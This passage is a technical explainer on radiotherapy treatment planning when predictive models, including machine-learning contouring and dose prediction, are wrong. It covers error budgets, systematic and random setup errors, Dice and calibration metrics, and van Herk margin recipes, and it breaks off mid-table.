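# Designing decisions that stay safe when the predictive model feeding them is wrong: methods and evidence from radiotherapy

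## How a treatment plan is built from predictions, and how predictions go wrong

Radiotherapy is the medical use of ionising radiation, most often to treat cancer. Nearly two-thirds of cancer patients in the United States receive it, according to *Robust optimization in radiation therapy* (Fredriksson, 2017). The radiation kills cells by damaging their DNA. A dose high enough to eradicate a tumour also harms healthy tissue, so every patient needs a treatment plan, which is a set of machine settings that concentrates dose in the tumour and spares the organs beside it.

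A radiotherapy plan depends on predictions of where the tumour is, where the dose will fall and how the tissue will respond. All of these predictions are somewhat wrong, and a delivered dose cannot be taken back. Over several decades, the people who plan treatments have developed ways to measure these errors and choose actions that work despite them. Their methods are relevant to any decision procedure (a rule, optimiser or human process that turns a prediction into an action) that depends on an imperfect model. Machine-learning models now supply some of the predictions in radiotherapy itself.

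### One patient, from scan to last session

Suppose an oncologist prescribes 60 gray to a man with prostate cancer. One gray (Gy) is one joule of absorbed radiation energy per kilogram of tissue. The clinic first takes a CT scan of him in his treatment position. The scan records his anatomy on one morning, and the clinic uses it as a prediction of his anatomy at every later session.

The oncologist then uses the scan to outline the clinical target volume (CTV), the tissue that must receive the prescribed dose. For this patient it is the prostate, perhaps with the nearest part of the seminal vesicles. Staff also outline the organs at risk, the healthy organs whose dose must stay low. Here they are mainly the bladder and the rectum, which lies directly behind the prostate. Each outline, or contour, is an estimate of where a boundary runs. Two oncologists with the same scan draw different contours,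 and the differences can be large enough to change the dose and the outcome, as Chow notes in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (2026), a review of the planning process.

To allow for such errors, the planner adds a safety margin around the CTV to form the planning target volume (PTV). In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, a study at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used a directive that sets the margin at 4 mm towards the rectum and 6 mm in all other directions. The corresponding margins in *Automated prediction of dosimetric eligibility for hypofractionated prostate radiotherapy* (2017) were 7 mm and 10 mm. Clinics choose the width using formulas based on measured error sizes.

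In the next step, dose calculation, software uses the tissue densities in the scan to predict how much dose each small beam would leave in each part of the body. An optimiser then picks the beam intensities. This technique, intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), combines many small beams from several directions, typically of uneven intensity, so that their doses add up to a shape that fits the target. The International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU) wrote the reporting standard for IMRT.

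Treatment is spread over weeks because healthy cells repair their DNA better than cancer cells do, so a pause between doses favours the healthy cells. One schedule delivers 60 Gy in 20 sessions of 3 Gy, and an older one delivered 78 Gy in 39 sessions. Some schedules are much shorter. *Randomized phase II trial of MRI-guided salvage radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, a trial protocol for men who have already had surgery, compares 20 sessions with five. Staff reposition the patient at every session, and his bladder and rectum are filled differently each time. Treatment goes ahead on the assumption that the daily doses will add up to roughly what the software computed.

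### Which predictions now come from machine learning

Contouring is the step where machine learning is most widely used. A neural network trained on past contours outlines the organs, and staff correct the result. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, which every cancer centre in the United Kingdom answered, found that 81% of centres used AI for contouring and 35% used it for checking plans, the next most common use. A year earlier, only 63% of centres had used AI for any purpose, according to the college's announcement, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey in German-speaking countries, about two-thirds of 163 respondents reported using AI for contouring routinely.

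The corrections give a first idea of how wrong these contours are. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) reports reviewers' scores for 396 sets of AI contours in English hospitals. Reviewers left 15.9% as they were, made minor edits to 64.4% and moderate edits to 16.2%, and called for major edits to 3.5%. No breast case needed more than minor edits. Prostate and head-and-neck cases needed the most editing.

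Dose prediction is the other clinical use of learned models. The network takes the contours and predicts a dose for every point in the body, close to what planners achieved for similar patients. Because the prediction is based on past plans rather than a physical calculation, it may be a dose that no machine can deliver. A second step, dose mimicking, therefore searches for machine settings whose computed dose is as close as possible to the predicted one. In *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* (2025), one mouse click starts the whole process, and a plan is ready about ten minutes later.

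Automatic planning is much less common than automatic contouring. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world implementation patterns and perceptions of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, surveyed 80 professionals, 68 of whom used AI. Of these, 88.2% used it for contouring and 23.5% for treatment planning. Both shares may be too high, because the respondents were volunteers and many were probably early adopters. In the Netherlands, Vroegindeweij, Heising and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways towards AI implementation in Radiotherapy*, interviewed staff at 18 centres and counted eleven successful introductions of automatic contouring and seven of automatic planning.

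Where clinics use automatic planning, people still do a good deal of the work. Van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use*, describe 28 months of practice in Groningen with 78 throat cancer patients. After the automatic steps, a planner spent about two hours adjusting each plan, and then a physician, a planner and a physicist reviewed it slice by slice. They accepted all 78 plans. Results are weaker without human help. Van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy*, found that 43% of fully automatic plans met every clinical goal.

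### The planning problem in symbols

To compute anything, the software divides the patient into small boxes called voxels and each beam into narrow beamlets. *Warm-IP* (2026), a paper on solving such problems faster, gives typical sizes: 100,000 to a million voxels and 1,000 to 10,000 beamlets. Let w be the list of beamlet intensities and d the list of voxel doses. Then

d = Dw

where the entry Dᵢⱼ of the matrix D is the predicted dose in voxel i when beamlet j alone runs at one unit of intensity. In its simplest form the planning problem is:

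minimise the sum of dᵢ over all voxels i in the organs at risk,

subject to dᵢ ≥ 60 Gy for every voxel i in the target, d = Dw, and w ≥ 0.

The last condition is needed because a beam cannot remove dose. The solution is the nominal plan, which is the best plan if every prediction is exactly right. Every entry of D is a prediction, and so are the two sets of voxels labelled "target" and "organ at risk", which come from the contours. A contouring error therefore changes the problem the optimiser solves.

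Planning software usually relaxes this version, since a voxel at the edge of the target may touch the rectum and no beam can give 60 Gy to one and nothing to the other. In *OpenGray* (2026), a benchmark for AI planning agents, the requirement on a target of N voxels becomes a penalty,

(p/N) · Σ [l − dᵢ]₊²

where l is the desired dose, p is a priority between 0 and 1,000, and [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. With l = 60, a voxel at 59 Gy contributes 1 to the sum and a voxel at 57 Gy contributes 9. Nothing forbids an underdose; it has a price, and the optimiser will accept it if the saving elsewhere is larger. Dose mimicking fits the same frame. If d̂ is the dose that a network predicts, the optimiser looks for the w that makes a weighted distance between Dw and d̂ smallest. In *RadOncGym* (2026), a research environment for this step, twelve weights set how much each part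 of the body counts.

Clinicians judge the finished plan by dose-volume statements. The MD Anderson directive requires D98% ≥ 57 Gy for the prostate PTV, which means that at least 98% of that volume must receive 57 Gy (95% of the prescribed 60 Gy) or more. D98% is found by ranking the PTV's voxels from the highest dose to the lowest and reading the dose 98% of the way down the list. The requirement doesn't limit how low the dose to the coldest 2% can be, or where that 2% lies. A cold spot at the rim of the PTV is mostly in the margin, but one in the middle of the tumour would matter a great deal. For organs at risk, the statements set upper limits. At most 15% of the rectum may receive 56 Gy or more, and at most 3% may receive 60 Gy or more.

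All these numbers describe the computed dose in the contoured volumes as they were on the day of the scan. A plan can meet all of them even when the dose the patient receives does not.

### Kinds of error

How much harm an error does depends largely on whether it repeats at every session. A systematic error stays the same throughout one patient's treatment but differs between patients, with standard deviation Σ. A random error changes from session to session, with standard deviation σ. Suppose a patient's rectum was unusually full on the morning of the scan and pushed his prostate 3 mm forward. The plan then aims 3 mm too far forward at all 20 sessions and underdoses the same strip of tissue at the back each time. If instead his position varies randomly from day to day with σ = 3 mm, the daily shifts blur the edge of the dose and mostly cancel. Their average over n sessions has standard deviation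 σ/√n, which is about 0.7 mm for 20 sessions. For five sessions it is 1.3 mm, so short schedules benefit less from this averaging.

A learned model's errors can look random across a test set and still be systematic for each patient. For example, a contouring network may draw the back of the prostate too far forward in some patients and too far back in others, with errors that average zero over the test set. But the network runs only once for each patient, and the plan built from that contour is used at every session, so the same error is repeated throughout the patient's treatment.

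A second difference is between a wrong parameter and a wrong model form. Lung tumours move as the patient breathes, and planners can model the total dose as an average over the phases of the breath, weighted by the time spent in each. Suppose a plan assumes the patient spends half the time in each of two phases, and one part of the tumour would receive 40 Gy if the whole treatment took place in the first phase and 80 Gy if it took place in the second. The planned dose is the average, 60 Gy. If the patient actually spends 70% of the time in the first phase during treatment, the dose is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52 Gy. The formula still holds, and the error comes from the assumed time share. Fredriksson describes this as a known weakness of plans optimised on an averaged dose. Better measurement can fix it, as can a plan that tolerates a range of time shares.

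Margins in proton therapy fail because they rely on a false assumption about how misalignment affects the dose. A margin works if a misaligned patient receives the planned dose distribution, merely shifted by a few millimetres. This is nearly true for the photon beams used in most treatments. Protons, however, stop at a depth that depends on the density of the tissue they cross, so a small misalignment can deform the whole distribution. Fredriksson shows a plan that uses a margin and covers the target when there is no error, but underdoses it after a shift. Measuring the shifts more carefully would not help much. Proton planners therefore turned to optimising against the worst of several computed error scenarios.

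Finally, a clinic's records show how often a model errs, and by how much, on patients who resemble those in the records, but they show little about a patient unlike any of them. Chow notes that deep-learning contours can get worse on such patients. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) points out that dose-prediction models also learn an institution's planning habits and can become outdated as techniques change. *A multi-centre evaluation of deep learning based radiotherapy planning* (2025) found, for example, that a dose-prediction system for breast cancer with its initial settings produced fewer plans that met the clinical goals than ordinary planning did. It caught up only after the investigators retuned it on patients from four hospitals. In Groningen, staff planned treatment for four patients entirely by hand because of anatomical difficulties such as dental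 fillings.

### Why a model that is right on average can still be unsafe

Too little dose in the tumour may let the cancer return, and too much may injure the rectum. These harms differ in size, so a plan whose dose errors average zero may not be the safest. In an invented example, the delivered dose is equally likely to be 3 Gy above or 3 Gy below the prediction, each gray of underdose causes 4 units of harm, and each gray of overdose causes 1. Aiming exactly at the prescription gives an average error of zero and an average harm of (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5. Aiming 3 Gy higher raises the average error to 3 Gy but lowers the average harm to (0 + 6)/2 = 3.

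Optimisation makes prediction errors more harmful because it removes any safety margin that its inputs do not require. In the planning problem above, lower beam intensities reduce the dose to the organs, so the optimiser lowers them until the predicted dose in the hardest-to-cover target voxels is exactly the minimum allowed. If the prediction error in such a voxel is symmetric around zero, the true dose falls below that minimum half the time, however small the error is.

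Court and colleagues deliberately entered a 3 mm margin instead of the standard one for four of 20 automatically planned patients. Every resulting plan met its dose goals on the PTV that the software had used. On the correct PTV, the median D98% for the prostate was 56.2 Gy instead of 59.0, below the required 57. For the pelvic lymph nodes, the median fell from 44.9 Gy, only about a quarter of a gray above the 44.65 Gy requirement, to 41.8. The prostates themselves might still have received enough dose if the patients had lain perfectly still, but the plans had lost protection against movement. Two of the five physicists who checked the plans missed every wrong margin, and the three who caught them all also flagged many correct ones.

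Selecting the plan with the best predictions adds a subtler bias. If ten candidate plans would all give the rectum a true mean dose of 40 Gy, and a model's predictions scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2 Gy, the lowest of the ten predictions will be about 37 Gy on average. The optimiser returns the plan with that prediction, so the predicted dose for the chosen plan is about 3 Gy too low on average, even though the model has no bias over the ten plans. A real optimiser searches over thousands of intensities, which gives it far more opportunity to find errors that make a plan look better than it is.

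A clinic must therefore measure each kind of error separately, then protect the decision against these errors with margins, robust plans or limits on the probability of failure. It must then test the whole procedure, including the optimiser and human checks, and keep monitoring it once patients depend on it.

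## Measuring how wrong the predictions are

An error budget lists the sources of error in a prediction and the measured size of each. For position errors, a clinic can fill in much of the list from images it already takes. Before a session, staff image the patient on the treatment table, align the image with the planning scan, and record how far the anatomy is from its planned position in the left–right, head–foot and front–back directions.

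One such reading is a poor guide to a patient's average shift. The Royal College of Radiologists' *On target 2* (2021), British guidance on imaging during treatment, includes the readings for one man's prostate over 11 sessions. At the first session the prostate lay 6.3 mm from its planned position on the front–back axis, and at the second it was exactly in place. Over the whole course the mean shift was 0.5 mm, with a standard deviation of 2.1 mm. If staff had used the first image to move him by 6.3 mm for every later session, they would have introduced a systematic error of about 6 mm.

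### The group mean, Σ and σ

The clinic repeats the measurement in a group of patients who all have the same treatment technique, and works out three numbers for each axis. Let mᵢ be the mean shift of patient i over the sessions, and sᵢ the standard deviation of that patient's daily shifts around mᵢ. For P patients,

M = (m₁ + … + m_P) / P

Σ = √( [(m₁ − M)² + … + (m_P − M)²] / (P − 1) )

σ = √( (s₁² + … + s_P²) / P )

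M is the group mean, the part of the error that all patients share. Σ is the standard deviation of the patients' means, and σ is the root mean square of their individual standard deviations, sᵢ. An earlier version of the guidance, *On target* from the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine (IPEM), used the plain average of the sᵢ for σ. The root mean square gives more weight to patients who move a lot.

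Suppose four patients have mean shifts of 1, −2, 3 and 2 mm along one axis, and standard deviations of 1.5, 2.5, 2 and 2 mm. The means add up to 4, so M = 1 mm. They differ from M by 0, −3, 2 and 1 mm, and the squares of these differences add up to 14, so Σ = √(14/3), or about 2.2 mm. The squares of the standard deviations add up to 16.5, so σ = √(16.5/4), or about 2.0 mm.

An M that differs clearly from zero usually has one cause, such as a misaligned laser or a network that draws every contour too far forward. The clinic should find and remove that cause. Widening the margin instead would irradiate extra healthy tissue on both sides of the target to cover an error on one side. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, a clinic may ignore M if it is smaller than 0.4Σ. In the example 0.4Σ is about 0.9 mm, so an M of 1 mm would call for an investigation. But with only four patients,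 the standard error of M, Σ/√P, is 1.1 mm, so M could be entirely due to chance.

### How many patients a clinic needs

Four patients are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to estimate Σ reliably. The standard error of an estimated Σ is roughly Σ/√(2N − 2) for N patients, which is 10% of Σ with 51 patients, 16% with 20 and about 41% with four. This approximation is crude for very small groups, and the chi-squared method in HELM's mathematics workbook *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008) is more accurate. If the patients' means follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for Σ in the example is 1.2 to 8.1 mm. The same estimate from 20 patients would have an interval of 1.6 to 3.2 mm.

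IPEM recommends at least 20 patients with at least five images each. The number of images matters because a patient's mean over n images still contains some random error, which adds σ²/n to the variance of the means. With σ = 2.0 mm and three images per patient, a true Σ of 2.2 mm would be estimated as about 2.5 mm.

In a short course of treatment, this extra term reflects real error, because the daily shifts have little chance to average out. *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy* therefore uses an effective systematic error, Σ_eff² = Σ² + σ²/N, where N is now the number of sessions. If the four patients' figures came from long courses and the clinic switched to five sessions, the effective systematic error would rise from 2.2 to about 2.3 mm.

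Thengumpallil, Racine and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective analysis of the impact of respiratory motion in treatment margins*, concluded that 15 patients are enough. They applied the bootstrap, which draws many artificial groups at random from the real one, to data from 30 lung cancer patients. Above 15 patients, the calculated margins no longer differed significantly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the formula above still gives a standard error of 19% at 15 patients, and resampling 30 people cannot reveal kinds of patient who were not among them. Their data do support measuring locally. On the front–back axis, the systematic error in locating the tumour was 1.5 mm in their own clinic, compared with the 0.9 mm they had been using from the literature.

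### Adding the sources together

Independent errors partly cancel, because two of them are seldom large in the same direction in the same patient. Their variances add, so the total is the square root of the sum of squares:

Σ_total² = Σ₁² + Σ₂² + Σ₃² + …

Independent systematic errors add in quadrature, so errors of 3 mm and 4 mm combine to 5 mm, where plain addition would give 7 mm. Random errors combine by the same rule, separately from the systematic ones.

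Moran, Roche and colleagues (2026), in *Determination of institute-specific CTV-to-PTV prostate margins*, published the full budget of a hospital in Cork that images its prostate patients at every session. These are the systematic errors in three of the six directions, in millimetres:

| Source | Left | Head | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contouring | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.25 |
| Rotation of the prostate | 0.56 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
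| Movement during the session | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Machine accuracy | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Change of shape | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Total Σ | 1.48 | 2.58 | 2.10 |

Contouring was the largest systematic error in every direction. Because the errors are added in quadrature, the largest one matters even more than the table suggests. Towards the head, removing the shape-change error would lower the total from 2.58 to 2.56 mm, while halving the contouring error would lower it to 1.96 mm.

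To measure the contouring term, two oncologists each outlined the prostates of ten patients twice, several weeks apart. At the top of the prostate, a patient's four contours spanned 4.0 mm on average. The range of four draws from a normal distribution is on average about twice its standard deviation, which gives a standard deviation of 1.94 mm. For ten observers, the factor is about three. The Royal College of Radiologists uses this factor to convert a range of 6.6 mm between ten outlines of one prostate into an error of 2.2 mm. The College leaves out differences that arise because observers interpret the instructions differently. Like M, those differences need correcting at source, with a clearer protocol or more training.

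Some error budgets omit contouring error. Hirose, Sato and colleagues (2018), in *The potential failure risk of the cone-beam computed tomography-based planning target volume*, set it to zero on the grounds that their clinic used MRI for contouring and one oncologist approved every outline. A single approver removes the differences between observers, but any habitual error of that oncologist remains in every plan. The measured errors in this study also depended on the measuring method. Over 206 sessions, the random front–back movement of the prostate during treatment was 1.47 mm when staff tracked implanted gold markers and 1.08 mm when they matched soft tissue on a CT image.

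Quadrature also assumes that the sources are independent. If two errors have a common cause and always point the same way, their sizes add directly.

### When a network draws the contour

The error of a contouring network belongs in Σ because the same contour is used in every session. Suppose the clinic in the four-patient example measures a contouring error of 1.5 mm, expressed as a standard deviation between patients. The margin then has to cover a larger Σ of √(2.16² + 1.5²), or about 2.6 mm, while σ stays at 2.0 mm.

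The 1.5 mm has to come from a comparison with contours drawn by people. Chakraborty's teaching slides, *Errors and Margins in your clinical practice*, advise measuring the distance between the automatic contour and those of at least two independent experts. If staff correct the automatic contours before planning, the corrected version is the one to measure.

Experts whose contours are used to measure error should draw them from scratch. The systematic review *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* found that contours differ less between observers who start from an automatic outline, except in complex anatomy. But observers who edit the same outline may agree only because they all left the same mistake in place, so a clinic that estimates its contouring error from their agreement can underestimate it.

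In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff redraw the target and replan at each session, so part of the contouring error changes from day to day and becomes random. *Magnetic Resonance Guided Radiation Therapy (MRgRT) Prostate Motion and Margins* therefore counts the variation between one observer's repeated contours, 0.2 to 0.6 mm depending on the axis, as a random error. If half the variance of the 1.5 mm error in the example became random and nothing else changed, Σ would fall from 2.6 to 2.4 mm and σ would rise from 2.0 to 2.3 mm.

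*Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy* (Åström, Sibolt and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of ten bladder cancer patients in Copenhagen. Software outlined the bladder on one daily scan per patient, and seven trained technicians separately edited the result in about the time they would have in a real session. An oncologist and a physicist made the reference contour without a time limit. The unedited contours were on average 18.8% smaller than the reference, and nine of the ten were too small. Redrawing the bladder each morning with this software would therefore repeat the same kind of error rather than make it random. The edited contours were on average 5.3% too large, and in some patients the technicians shared an error. For example, all seven departed from the reference at the bottom of one patient's bladder, where the border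 is hard to see on the daily scan.

### Overlap scores and surface distances

Developers of contouring networks usually publish a Dice score. For two volumes A and B,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The score depends heavily on size. If a contour is 1 mm too small all round, a sphere with a radius of 20 mm gets a Dice of 0.92 and one with a radius of 5 mm gets 0.68.

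Surface Dice avoids much of this problem. It is the fraction of the two surfaces that lies within a chosen distance, the tolerance, of the other surface. *Improving confidence in MRI-based auto-segmentation via uncertainty assessment* (Kallehauge, Ren and Lassen-Ramshad, 2026) measured both scores in 15 brain cancer patients. A standard network had a median Dice of 0.94 for the brainstem and 0.56 for the thin optic tracts, but its surface Dice scores at a 1 mm tolerance were 0.88 and 0.86. The tolerance should be justified, as in *Segmentation of 71 Anatomical Structures*, which uses 2 mm because clinics that treat with photons start to intervene at deviations of about that size.

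Neither score shows the direction of an error or whether it is the same in every patient. *Radiomics as a measure superior to common similarity metrics for tumor segmentation* also points out this weakness of Dice. For a sphere with a 20 mm radius, a network that draws the contour 1 mm too small in every patient has a Dice of about 0.92 or 0.93, and so does a network that draws it 1 mm too small in half of them and 1 mm too large in the rest. The first network has an M of −1 mm and a Σ of zero, and adding a millimetre to each contour would fix it. The second has an M of zero and a Σ of about 1 mm, which the margin must cover. In Copenhagen, the median Dice was 0.84 for the unedited bladder contours and 0.87 for the edited ones, although the unedited contours were nearly a fifth too small and the edited ones were slightly too large.

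The missing information comes from signed surface distances, which measure how far the network's contour lies outside (positive) or inside (negative) the reference surface at each point. The mean distance over patients is the M for that part of the surface, and the standard deviation is its Σ. According to *An Inter-observer Study to Determine Radiotherapy Planning Target Volumes*, this standard deviation is the only usual measure of variation between observers that can go into a traditional margin recipe. The distances also show where the errors are. Åström and colleagues found the largest errors in the unedited bladder contours at the top, bottom and front, but did not propose a common allowance because the errors' locations and sizes varied so much between patients.

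An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the network does badly. In a congress report from the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO, 2025), Joëlle van Aalst described a check of the contouring network in Groningen. Metal in the body, such as a dental filling, leaves streaks called artefacts on a CT scan. For the oral cavity, surface Dice was 0.78 on scans with metal artefacts and 0.83 on scans without.

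The Groningen group then trained two versions of the network on 730 patients each, one with artefacts in 44% of the patients and one with none. The first scored 0.78 on ten test scans with artefacts and 0.84 on ten without, and the second scored 0.65 and 0.79. The group attributes the poorer contours to too few such cases in the training data. That explains the drop to 0.65, but a gap remained even when 44% of the training patients had artefacts. Part of that gap probably comes from the streaks, which obscure the anatomy however many examples the network has trained on. A single Σ for all patients would be too small for those with metal artefacts.

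### Uncertainty estimates from the model itself

A measured Σ describes past patients as a group, but several methods try to estimate the uncertainty for the current patient. A contouring network gives each voxel a number between 0 and 1, which developers treat as the probability that the voxel belongs to the organ. The contour usually runs where this number crosses 0.5.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. Kallehauge and colleagues trained five, each on a different four-fifths of 55 patients, and compared their outputs voxel by voxel. If all five give a voxel a probability of 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous there. If three give 1 and two give 0, the networks have learned different things from their limited data. Mutual information separates these cases. It is the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the averaged probability, minus the average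 entropy of the five probabilities. Its value is zero in the first case and 0.97 bits in the second, close to the maximum of 1.

Dropout sampling needs only one network. The software runs it many times on the same scan and switches off a random selection of its internal units each time, so the contour varies. The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a model that uses this method to draw 95% confidence bands around the CTV after prostate surgery, when the scan shows no tumour to outline.

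Both methods measure how much versions of one model differ. If every version was trained on contours that were too small, all of them will draw small contours and the estimated uncertainty will be low. Another approach is to train on human disagreement. Kim, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to draw three contours for each of 55 cervical cancer cases: an inner one around tissue they were confident about, the standard one, and an outer one at the furthest plausible boundary. Their network produces 16 plausible contours per patient, which had a Dice score of 0.85 to 0.88 against the consensus of several observers in six test cases. For breast cancer, an abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026) describes combining the outputs of models tuned to individual observers into a band. Experts' contours fell well within the band, while trainee doctors' contours strayed from it, mainly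 at the top and bottom.

The shape of the variation matters as well as its size. *Latent-to-Latent Flow for Volumetric Stochastic Segmentation* (2026) compared sampled contours with contours drawn by ten experts, which crossed one another in many places. A stochastic segmentation network scored well numerically, but its contours differed only by being larger or smaller overall, and the investigators judged them unsuitable for planning. Kim and colleagues use the same type of network, and their training data might encourage the same fault because an inner contour always lies within an outer one.

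### Testing calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the voxels to which it gives a probability of 0.9 should lie inside the organ. The usual test sorts voxels into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the fraction inside the organ, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of voxels. The result is the expected calibration error. For example, if 200 voxels have a probability of 0.9 but only 150 lie inside, the gap is 0.15. If another 800 voxels have a probability of 0.1 and 80 lie inside, the gap is zero, and the overall error is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. Voxels far from the contour are easy to classify and dilute the error, so Kallehauge and colleagues counted only those within 10 mm of the reference contour.

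One study compared a standard network design with one that had a deeper encoder, the part that extracts features from the image. The deeper design lowered the calibration error from 0.09 to 0.06 for the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, and from 0.10 to 0.08 for the pituitary gland. For the hippocampi it stayed at 0.14, the worst of all the organs, although their Dice was above 0.8. The deeper design also lowered the uncertainty estimates more than its accuracy justified. For the pituitary, mutual information fell to about one-fiftieth of its value with the standard design, while surface Dice worsened from 0.68 to 0.63. Lower estimated uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of smaller errors, at least in this test of 15 patients from one hospital.

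*An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2026) applied calibration tests to networks that predict tumour control and side effects in head and neck cancer. Uncertainty estimates from ensembles and dropout sampling tracked accuracy well, but one measure of uncertainty, mutual information, was unstable for these yes-or-no outcomes.

If a model is badly calibrated, developers can rescale its uncertainties using patients they kept out of training. *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling* calibrated a network that computes dose this way, using 383 beam segments from ten patients. For errors that repeat within a patient, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 383.

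## Setting a safety margin

A margin recipe turns measured errors into the width of the strip that planners add around the CTV. Marcel van Herk and colleagues published the best-known recipe in 2000. Its short form is

margin = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ

where Σ and σ are the total systematic and random errors along one axis, which the clinic has estimated and added up as in the previous section. A margin of this width is supposed to ensure that 90% of patients receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose throughout the CTV. Both coefficients come from a short calculation that rests on several assumptions.

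### Systematic errors shift the dose

The derivation starts from an idealised target, a rigid sphere, and a dose that fits the PTV exactly. Suppose every point within a distance m of the sphere receives at least 95% of the prescription. A patient's systematic error moves the sphere by x, y and z millimetres along the three axes, by the same amount at every session. The whole sphere stays inside the well-dosed region as long as

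√(x² + y² + z²) ≤ m

If the three shifts x, y and z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation Σ, then (x² + y² + z²)/Σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Ninety per cent of that distribution lies below 6.25, which is 2.5². So 90% of patients have a combined shift no longer than 2.5Σ, and a margin of 2.5Σ covers them.

The coefficient is larger than the 1.64 that covers 90% of shifts along a single axis, because a patient has to be in the right place in all three directions at once. The coefficient also depends on the share of patients the clinic chooses to cover. Covering 95% instead of 90% would take 2.8Σ, and covering 99% would take 3.4Σ.

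### Random errors blur the edge of the dose

At the edge of a beam, the dose falls off over several millimetres in a zone called the penumbra. The derivation models this falloff as a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation σp of 3.2 mm. On this curve, the dose reaches 95% at a point 1.64σp, or 5.2 mm, inside the point where it is 50%.

Over a long course of treatment, the random shifts add up many slightly displaced copies of this edge. Their average is again a cumulative normal curve, but a flatter one, with standard deviation √(σ² + σp²). The 50% point stays where it was, while the 95% point moves inwards until it is 1.64√(σ² + σp²) away. To put it back, the planner has to move the beam edge outwards by the difference. The full recipe is therefore

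margin = 2.5Σ + 1.64√(σ² + σp²) − 1.64σp

With σ = 2 mm, the random part of the margin is about 0.9 mm under the full formula and 1.4 mm under the short form, which replaces it with 0.7σ. The two agree when σ is about 3.3 mm. Below that, the short form gives a slightly larger margin than needed, and above it the margin is too small. For σ = 5 mm, the short form gives 3.5 mm, but the full formula gives 4.5 mm.

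The factor of 1.64 assumes that one beam or two opposing beams form each edge of the dose. In most plans, other beams cross the same edge, and the dose they add there changes little when the patient shifts, so blurring does less harm. *The width of margins in radiotherapy treatment plans* (van Herk, McKenzie and Mijnheer, 2000) gives the correction for up to six beams. In a three-beam plan, the factor can fall to 1.04 in the plane of the beams.

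The factor also depends on the dose level. *Reducing the margin in prostate radiotherapy* gives a general formula in which one coefficient depends on the share of patients and the other depends on the dose level. Stereotactic treatments, which deliver very large doses in a few sessions, often surround the target with the 80% dose level instead of the 95% level. The 80% level is nearer the 50% point, where blurring moves the curve less. For the 80% level, *An Inter-observer Study to Determine Radiotherapy Planning Target Volumes* uses 2.5Σ + 0.4σ.

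A millimetre of systematic error adds about three and a half times as much to the margin as a millimetre of random error, so clinics put most effort into finding systematic errors, which repeat.

### The example patients' margin

For the four patients of the previous section, σ is 2.0 mm and the total Σ, with the contouring error of 1.5 mm included, is 2.6 mm. The short recipe gives 2.5 × 2.63 + 0.7 × 2.03, or 8.0 mm. (The full formula gives 7.5 mm.) The same calculation for other sizes of contouring error gives:

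| Contouring error | Total Σ | Margin | PTV for a 44 cm³ prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 mm | 6.8 mm | 99 cm³ |
| 1.5 mm | 2.6 mm | 8.0 mm | 112 cm³ |
| 3 mm | 3.7 mm | 10.7 mm | 145 cm³ |

The last column treats the prostate as a sphere. Even with perfect contours, the PTV is more than twice the size of the prostate.

A perfect contouring network would reduce this clinic's margin by only 1.2 mm, and halving the contouring error would reduce it by 0.9 mm, because the 2.2 mm position error dominates the quadrature sum. If daily imaging halved the position error, the margin would fall to 6.0 mm. A worse network, with a contouring error of 3 mm, would add 2.7 mm to the margin on every side and enlarge the PTV by about 30%.

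Better contouring reduces the margin mainly in clinics that have already dealt with position errors through good imaging. In the Cork hospital, which images patients daily, halving the contouring error would take 1.6 mm off the margin towards the head.

Planners also have to apply the margin in three dimensions. A CT scan is a stack of slices, and planners once drew the margin by hand in each slice, without extending it to the slices above and below. Stroom (2000), in *Safety Margins for Geometrical Uncertainties in Radiotherapy*, compared this method with an algorithm that expands every voxel of the CTV in all three directions. In ten prostate patients, the slice-by-slice margin was more than 1 cm too narrow in places, and for some target shapes the predicted probability of tumour control fell by 15%.

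### What the margin is supposed to guarantee

The recipe requires that, in 90% of patients, even the coldest point of the CTV receives at least 95% of the prescribed dose over the whole course. In the other 10%, some part of the CTV receives less than that, and the recipe sets no limit on how much less. If the errors are normally distributed, only one patient in a hundred has a shift longer than 3.4Σ. The recipe allows for 2.5Σ, so in nine out of ten misses the shift exceeds the allowance by less than 0.9Σ, which is 2.3 mm in the example. A later section treats this kind of requirement as a chance constraint, which may fail with at most a stated probability.

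Other recipes have different aims. *4DCT and CBCT based PTV margin in Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy(SBRT)* lists several of them, and these are the three best known, with the margins they give for the four patients:

| Recipe | Formula | Aim | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
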